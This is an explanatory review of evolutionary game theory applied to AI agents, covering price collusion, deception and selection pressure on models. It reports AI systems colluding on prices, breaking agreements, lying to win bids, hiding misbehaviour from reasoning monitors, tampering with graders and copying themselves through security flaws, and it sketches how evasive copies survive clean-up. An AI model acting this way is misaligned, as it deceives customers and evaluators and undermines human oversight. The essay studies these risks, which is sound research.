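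The tournaments don't show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its forgiveness.

Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long match with rare mistakes, they average 2.25 points per round, the same as two players who choose each move by tossing a coin. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations that made such mistakes. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started, but a version that forgives about one defection in three then replaced it.

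### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who looks only at the last round can control how the two players' long-run payoffs are related. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant, after the mathematics of their proof. Some are extortionate, such as the one below, which ensures that its user gains three times as much as the opponent above the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

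| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

To see why it works, compare each probability with what the extortioner just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The differences are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. In every row, the difference equals

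$$\frac{1}{26}\left[(\text{own payoff} - 1) - 3\,(\text{opponent's payoff} - 1)\right]$$

Over a long match, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these differences must average zero. The average payoffs $S_X$ of the extortioner and $S_Y$ of the opponent therefore satisfy

$$S_X - 1 = 3\,(S_Y - 1)$$

whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always defects leaves both players with 1. One who always cooperates earns about 1.91, and the extortioner earns 3.73. A learner that simply follows its own payoff will give in, like the firm in the earlier example that learned to accept low output.

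An extortioner never falls behind its opponent, so extortion does well when two players compete for rank. In a large population, its success depends on its payoffs across all its matches. Two extortioners earn only 1 each, since neither can get three times the other's gain, and an extortioner also earns 1 against tit-for-tat. A rare extortioner therefore does badly in a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from each other. Extortioners can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but they stop spreading at 4/9 of the population because they increasingly meet each other.

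Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reported in 2013 that extortion could persist in very small populations but not in large ones, where it helped break up groups of defectors and then gave way to more cooperative strategies.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Sellers in the same market face a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated one in 2020, with two pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and customers partly prefer one product to the other, so a seller who charges more than its rival still keeps some buyers. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

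| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| 1.66 | 1.47 | 19.6 | 29.7 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The second is what a monopolist who owned both sellers would choose. A seller can gain by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66. But if its rival responds by charging 1.47 forever, the cut pays only if the seller values next period's profit at less than about 39% of this period's.

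Calvano's programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $p$ in situation $s$. Here, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

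The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight a new result gets, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

After training, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. They had no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices over several periods. The temporary price war made the original cut unprofitable.

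High prices alone would be weaker evidence of collusion, because a learner can also reach them by exploring too little. Suppose a seller tries a price of 1.66 early in training, when its rival charges 1.47, and earns 19.6. Both sellers later drift up to 1.92 and earn 33.8. The old result now makes 1.66 look bad, and if the seller has stopped experimenting, it never discovers that 1.66 would now earn 41.2, so prices stay high without either seller threatening the other.

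Several studies support this explanation. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated learners that also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, and prices fell close to the competitive level. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some seemingly collusive results come from imperfect exploration. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that small changes to exploration rules can change the outcome.

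In Calvano's experiment, the programs learned to retaliate against a forced price cut, which suggests that exploration alone doesn't explain why prices rose. But exploration may still have contributed. It is also doubtful that firms would use Q-learners, because they often need hundreds of thousands of periods to train and competitors can exploit them.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

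The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first prompt, and sometimes so far above the monopoly price that both sellers would have earned more by charging less. Repeating the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 gave an average price of 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

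To test whether the models kept prices up to avoid a price war, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced the models' notes with sentences about avoiding one. This raised the next price by only 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes about undercutting the rival lowered the next price by 0.038.

Evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. When one seller lowered its price by 1, the other's next price was lower on average by only 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.02 with the second. If the larger response applied to big price cuts too, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would eventually bring its rival's price down to about 1.87 and earn about 39 per period instead of 33.8. The models may have reacted more strongly to large cuts, but these figures suggest that prices stayed high partly because neither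 model did enough to undercut the other.

The effect also varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a replication using DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but average prices with the second prompt were below it. In a further test, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) told its agents at the start to expect prices near the competitive level. Even a small reasoning model, with seven billion parameters, moved from that level to collusive prices, so a high starting point can't explain the result.

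### Cooperation over generations of language models

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether language models would become cooperative over generations. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw some of the recipients' past actions. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

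In one experiment, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over ten generations, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Letting agents spend resources to punish others improved Claude's results further, but not those of the other two models. Results also differed between runs of the same model. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that the same selection rule can produce very different societies depending on the starting strategies.

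Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and more successful players became more common in the next phase. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When this chance was 75%, Google's model defected almost all the time, while OpenAI's kept cooperating and did badly. Defecting was right by the earlier calculation, because a 25% chance of another round is too small for any threat to sustain cooperation.

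Scarcity may also affect how much agents trade. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) counted 29 trades in a simulated survival game when food was moderately scarce and 8 to 12 when it was plentiful or very scarce, but it ran most settings only once.

### Training models to win an audience

Players in the games so far receive accurate payoffs, but an agent that competes for customers or voters depends on what its audience believes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The title refers to competition in which each party sacrifices something valuable to get ahead and all end up worse off.

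Training worked as follows:

1. The model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two competing messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the comments.

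GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material and looked for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean training had not changed the model's appeal.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
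| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric in election messages also increased, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. The largest rise in disinformation was from about one post in 60 to one in 21, which El and Zou report as a 188.6% increase.

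The results don't show that the models won because they lied more. Llama's false sales pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points and its win rate by 5.9. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, lying would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen became less honest in sales but gained almost nothing, and Llama became more popular on social media while posting fewer falsehoods. Most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

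The gain in appeal seems to carry over to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Neither the simulated audience nor the training method penalised false claims, so nothing in training discouraged those that came with a more persuasive style.

### The Bidding Arena

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when language models revise their own behaviour under competition. Its test, the Bidding Arena, has 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. Each agent has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and schedule. The client sees only what the agents say, while an auditor compares their statements with the profiles.

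In one scenario, a client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days, and neither of the two bidders can honestly promise to meet both limits. One can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

Six models took part. After a session, one bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when nobody had told the bidders they could lie.

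| Model | Wins before revision | Wins after | Sessions with a lie before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Every model lied in at least 84% of sessions before revision. The share of an agent's turns that contained a lie was 12 to 20 percentage points higher after revision, reaching 78% for GPT-5.

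The rise in wins is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from a change in format. The "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder made a single proposal. Both bidders won so rarely that most of these sessions seem to have had no winner, which Ying and colleagues don't explain. When bidders debated over several turns without any revision, one of them nearly always won. The deception figures also seem inconsistent. With one turn per session, the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of turns with a lie, but the paper reports that Qwen lied in 88% of sessions and 52% of turns.

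The experiment also doesn't test evolutionary stability, which is a strategy's ability to persist when a few agents using a different one enter the population. Testing this would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of liars and letting the more successful strategy spread. In this experiment, one bidder revised its instructions once and its opponent didn't change.

Agents advised to be honest could also win. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract after advice to protect its credibility and not lie, though about 40% of its turns still contained a lie. Deceptive strategies carried over better to nine new scenarios. Qwen won all nine after advice to deceive and about two thirds after advice to be honest, a difference of only about three scenarios.

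GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, so one model's quirks could have shaped the results. Human experts agreed with its choice of winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions and largely agreed on which turns were deceptive. The client's instructions seem more important. Under them, the client judged whether a bidder had *promised* to meet the requirements, and no bidder ever had to deliver.

### What tips the result

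Cooperation based on threats requires players who care about the future and can see what others have done. Keppo and colleagues varied both conditions in a pricing game between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They told sellers to maximise profit over either a long or a short period, and limited some sellers' access to competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
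| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |

The threat of a future price war does little to deter a short-sighted seller from cutting prices, and a seller with poor data may not notice a rival's price cut in time to punish it. Three sellers took longer than two to reach high prices, but their prices ended up higher. Adding more sellers eventually made collusion fail. A difference in model size barely mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

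However, patience is hard to control through a prompt. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the models wrote more about avoiding price wars than before.

Agents that can communicate may either collude or deceive each other. In July 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines and let them email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to press coverage quoted by Reece (2026). Sol didn't win the contest by breaking the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance. In an earlier contest that Fish and colleagues mention, models used communication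 to collude.

Whether deception is profitable depends on whether anyone checks the claims and what happens to a liar who is caught. Suppose a lie raises a bidder's chance of winning a contract worth 1 from 20% to 40%, and the client cancels the contract if it discovers the lie. Lying is then more profitable than honesty unless the client discovers at least half of all lies. If other clients also hear about the lie and the bidder loses future contracts worth 4, discovering one lie in ten removes that advantage. Repetition can therefore support honesty as it supports cooperation, but only if future clients learn about past behaviour. In the Bidding Arena, nobody checked claims and bidders had no lasting reputation.

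The result also depends on whether selection rewards each seller's own profit or the sellers' combined profit. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing sellers different prompts, the seller whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. As in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the more profitable prompt from each such match would favour lower prices, even though two sellers with the other prompt earn more together.

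In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two competing sellers, both copies of GPT-5.2, the same prompt. Another language model revised the prompt over three rounds to raise the sellers' total profit. Because both sellers used the same prompt, a revision couldn't succeed by helping one beat the other. The revised prompts told sellers to raise prices along with their competitor's and to hold a steady gap between them. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, including in new markets. Total profit didn't change significantly, so the revisions mainly improved coordination between sellers that were already charging high prices.

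Changing the rewards can also push prices down. Garra compared three remedies for high prices. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but didn't eliminate it. Charging sellers for the expected damages from overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The strongest remedy was a third seller that set its prices at random, which pushed the other two below the competitive benchmark for that market. A random seller doesn't respond to threats, so the others gain nothing by not undercutting it.

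## Is selection already acting on AI systems, and which traits would it favour?

Companies build on the AI models that do well and retire the others, and users pass on prompts that work. This already meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. Some researchers expect it to produce selfish systems that resist control, while others expect obedient ones, because people still decide which systems to copy. The little evidence so far suggests that selection favours whatever traits the market or the evaluator rewards, plus any that happen to come with them, and these need not include strategic skill.

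### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. All the prompts began as variations on the same two sentences.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per round for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting one from the five most profitable survivors. It was told to vary the prompt but not what earned money.

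In a neutral version without payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
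| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, the average agent lost about 210 per round in either market. To break even, it had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The model had no separate space for private reasoning, so the second market charged agents for any working they wrote out. Prompts in that market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations. The second market was still changing at the end, since an agent that writes 160 tokens loses 60 per round.

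No agent knew the payment rules or that it could go bankrupt, and none received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so the agents couldn't have been scheming. They also had no strategic decisions to make, because they never traded or bargained, and the best answer to a problem didn't depend on the other agents' answers.

### How selection on one trait changes another

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing there penalised accuracy. The Price equation helps explain this. George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on animal conflict, published it in the early 1970s, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

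$$\Delta \bar z = \text{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}\left[z' - z\right]$$

Here $z$ is any trait, $f$ is fitness, and $z'$ is the average value of the trait among an agent's copies. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change in the trait between parents and their copies, with each parent weighted by how many copies it leaves.

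Suppose half the agents are terse and 10% accurate, and half are wordy and 70% accurate. If each terse agent leaves three copies for every one left by a wordy agent, terse agents make up three quarters of the next generation. Average accuracy falls from 40% to 25%, so the first term is −15 points. If rewriting an agent's prompt also tends to raise its accuracy by 5 points, the second term is +5 and the net change is −10.

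In the neutral version, success was random, so the first term was zero on average. The rise from 38% to 67% must therefore have come from rewriting or chance. Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't rule out chance, because the rise was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

If rewriting caused the whole rise in the neutral runs, each rewrite would have added about 12 points of accuracy on average, since each run replaced 48 agents, or 2.4 for each of the 20 places. The market with fines replaced only about 19 agents per run, so the same effect would explain roughly 11 of the 57 points gained there. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome this tendency of rewrites to raise accuracy.

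Accuracy and token use are correlated traits. Among the 1,751 agents in the experiment, those that wrote more were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral version, so it comes from the model and not from the markets. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on several such traits at once. For accuracy $A$ and token use $T$, the expected change in average accuracy is

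$$\Delta \bar A = G_{AA}\,\beta_A + G_{AT}\,\beta_T$$

The selection gradient $\beta$ for a trait measures how fitness changes with that trait when the other trait stays fixed. $G_{AA}$ is the inherited variance in accuracy, and $G_{AT}$ is the inherited covariance between accuracy and token use.

In the token market, accuracy had no direct effect on earnings, so $\beta_A$ was zero. Accuracy still fell because $\beta_T$ was negative and $G_{AT}$ was positive. If agents that write 100 fewer tokens are typically 20 points less accurate, and their copies inherit the difference, selection that cuts average token use by 100 also lowers average accuracy by about 20 points.

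The equation also suggests two remedies. A market could reward accuracy directly, which would make $\beta_A$ positive, or the designers could weaken the link between the traits. An agent with a calculator, for example, could be both terse and accurate, so charging for tokens would probably do little harm.

In the market with fines, the same link should have raised token use. Token use did rise, but not significantly more than in the neutral version, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute only the other three changes in the two markets to selection. Their experiment used one model, one kind of task and a market that paid for wrong answers. The experiment shows that selection can change agents in a harmful way that nobody rewarded, but not how often this happens in real markets.

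### Selfish or domesticated?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI over humans. His reasoning, summarised in *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), is that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that erode human control. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because companies and governments adopt the most effective agents to keep up with rivals. Hendrycks expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals can evolve to help relatives or partners that return favours, but he doubts that these conditions would hold between humans and far more capable AI systems.

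Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks's argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to life in the wild, but only selection in the wild reliably produces selfishness. Breeders often prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing, so many breeds are meek. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, as they still did for AI systems when the paper was written. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision.

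Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is nearly the same, but they think even breeding could go wrong. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their April 2026 paper argues that animal breeders selected for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken it. The claim is that capability and controllability are correlated traits, like brevity and accuracy.

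In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But chess is a narrow task, and the example is less reassuring about agents that write software, because knowledge that helps an agent find security flaws for its owner could also help it get around restrictions.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argued in 2026 that selfishness is not the reason evolving AI is dangerous. The token market is consistent with that view, because its agents became useless to anyone who needed correct answers even though none had an interest in its own survival.

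### Who controls copying?

Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made varied copies of itself. Müller and colleagues think this picture is too centralised, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

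Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and people with different tastes bred very different dogs. Varied human preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction. This is a good reply as long as preferences differ, but most users of AI systems have to pay for computing power, so selection for low token use could be widespread.

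The two sides also interpret self-improving programs differently. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and those that do well on programming tests are more likely to produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution, while Boudry regards it as breeding because people chose the tests. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human judges the results. Parasites and deception have evolved there, but only inside a closed simulation.

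In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's comment on a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, along with their response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. Copying alone isn't selection either, but once systems can copy themselves without a person, control depends on stopping them.

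Imperfect attempts to remove AI systems that copy themselves would favour the copies that are hardest to find, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are an evasive variant, and each round of clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. After two rounds, about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones remain, so the evasive variant's share has risen from 0.1% to 71%.

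Boudry accepts this reasoning and even thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with neither side winning permanently, and points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But that record comes from species that evolved together over many generations, and Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction.

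In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing both how capable or deceptive the model is and how far the whole AI deployment has acquired the ability to evolve.

### Usefulness or its appearance?

Human control over copying makes AI safer only if people can tell which systems deserve to be copied. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can improve safety. Passengers care about crashes and hear about them, so an airline that neglects safety loses customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In the token market, by contrast, an agent lost nothing by being wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues note that nobody checks the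 answers in some real uses of AI either.

According to Müller and colleagues, selection can also change direction after a model's release. A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past content filters. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. That may be the right way to assign blame, but the comparison still implies that consumer choice can favour harmful products.

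The dispute over deception is partly about motives. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system that hides selfish goals from its evaluators must already have selfish goals, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms have drives because they must maintain themselves to survive, while a language model gets its goals from its users.

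Selection can still favour misleading behaviour, which requires no motive. Suppose users approve 60% of wrong answers that sound confident and 20% of wrong answers that sound hesitant. If developers build on the versions with the most approval, confident errors will spread. In that case, a model's future does depend on whether it misleads people, so Boudry's claim seems too strong.

Boudry also argues that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and cites a commentator who observes that newer models score better on alignment tests. But models that had only become better at passing the tests would also score better. Neither side offers data on what users' choices reward.

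Even honest testing can miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues stress that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry replies that breeders have always selected animals by visible traits, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a flawed model can do far more damage than a single flawed dog because every copy of the model shares the flaw.

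### How quickly do variants spread?

In natural selection, offspring typically inherit small variations from their parents, whereas AI developers often redesign systems extensively and borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development less Darwinian, because a system's success depends less on its line of descent. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, argue that selection can act faster on AI because systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

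Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, described in the first section, gives an estimate of the difference. Suppose one of two states of the world occurs 70% of the time, and one lineage bets on each state as often as it occurs while another bets on both equally often. The logarithm of the first lineage's size relative to the second grows by an average of 0.082 per generation. If the first lineage starts as one individual in a million, it needs about 168 generations to reach half the population, a wait that inherited learning avoids.

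When agents test variants of themselves, each extra variant speeds up adaptation by less than the one before. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. If the agents test variants against the wrong target, natural selection on real results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

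Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows how fast a small population can change. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the agents were descended from a single founder by the last round, which never happened in the neutral version.

### AI systems that design their successors

If AI systems design their own successors, the best design today may not have the most successful descendants. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power humans decide to give it.

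Suppose program A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A starts ahead, but after ten generations B's line is 256 times as large as A's. Long-run success therefore depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which measures how well a program's descendants do over many generations.

Harris proves that average fitness doesn't have to rise and can even fall to zero. In the simplest example, each program designs one successor that is a little worse than itself. Fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it. Locked copies keep a good design from disappearing merely because its other successors are worse.

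High fitness doesn't guarantee that a program is useful to people. Suppose evaluators try to score real performance, but a deceptive program can gain 3 points by making its work look better than it is. An honest program that performs at 10 scores 10, while an equally capable deceptive one scores 13. If programs can improve at both doing the work and exaggerating its quality, selection favours both abilities.

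Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for impressing evaluators, but an objective measure can still be the wrong one. In the token market, for example, token use was measured exactly, but accuracy collapsed.

The model also leaves out most strategic behaviour. Its programs don't communicate, and they don't adjust their designs in response to other programs or people. They can have deceptive traits, but they can't learn how a particular evaluator works and adapt to it.

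### Why selection might favour helping people

An AI system that depends on people may still gain no advantage by helping them. If it makes people richer and they spend the money on every AI system, its competitors benefit without helping. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how selection could still favour helpful behaviour. AI instances of the same lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. If people then restore mainly the lineages that helped them, helpful lineages are more likely to survive such failures.

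Suppose that 90% of generations are normal, and that in these a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the other 10%, a shared failure wipes out the lineage, and people restore one copy of each helpful instance and none of the others. A fully self-directed lineage disappears at the first failure. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is 40% helpful, growing by a factor of 1.8 in normal generations and keeping 40% of its size after a failure.

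The insurance is worthwhile only if people can recognise which instances helped. If people also restore self-directed instances at a rate above about 0.31 copies each, the fastest-growing lineage in this example contains no helpful instances. Lo and Zhao find a similar threshold for systems that can restore themselves. A growing AI population can have the same effect by leaving less of the limited human help for each instance.

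People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which systems were helpful takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people who don't check do better than those who do. As fewer people check, helping brings AI systems less advantage, and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

If evaluation is imperfect, a moderate penalty for self-directed behaviour can favour real compliance, while a harsher one can favour faking compliance or evading the evaluator. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the evolutionary model, good behaviour that exists only because of restrictions also erodes after the restrictions end.

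Even where selection favours some helpfulness, the human population may still decline. This result depends heavily on Lo and Zhao's assumptions that self-directed AI activity harms humans and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. The model therefore can't show whether AI will harm people, only what could follow if it does. If AI systems can't recover from failures without people, the same assumptions imply that AI can't drive the human population to zero.

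### Does selecting for usefulness produce strategic skill?

An AI system can be useful without being strategically competent. One that summarises documents can gain users by being cheap and accurate, without predicting what anyone else will do. Selection under fines likewise made the arithmetic agents better at their task, but not better at playing against others in any of the four senses set out at the start.

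Strategic skill and selfishness are also separate traits. A chess program is extremely good at countering an opponent's plans but has no goal of being copied. Similarly, selecting AI systems for success in negotiations could improve their strategic skill without giving them a desire to survive.

Strategic skill could still spread as a correlated trait. In the text games described earlier, general training in following instructions raised a model's win rates almost as much as self-play did. Companies that select models for general ability may therefore get better players without testing them on any game. The size of the improvement depends on how strong the correlation is, which nobody seems to have measured across generations of deployed systems.

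Competition for market share selects for strategic skill more directly when the product has opponents, as with agents that bid for contracts or set prices. A company that keeps its most profitable pricing agent is selecting for success against its competitors' agents. The pricing experiments showed that an agent may succeed by undercutting its competitors or by joining them in keeping prices high.

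Evaluation can also turn an ordinary task into a game. If an evaluator checks only part of the work, the highest-scoring approach depends on which part, and the evaluator may change its checks in response. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Nobody has shown that selection produced this behaviour. But if agents that fool the grader score higher, and developers use those scores to choose which models to build on, selection will favour skill at fooling graders.
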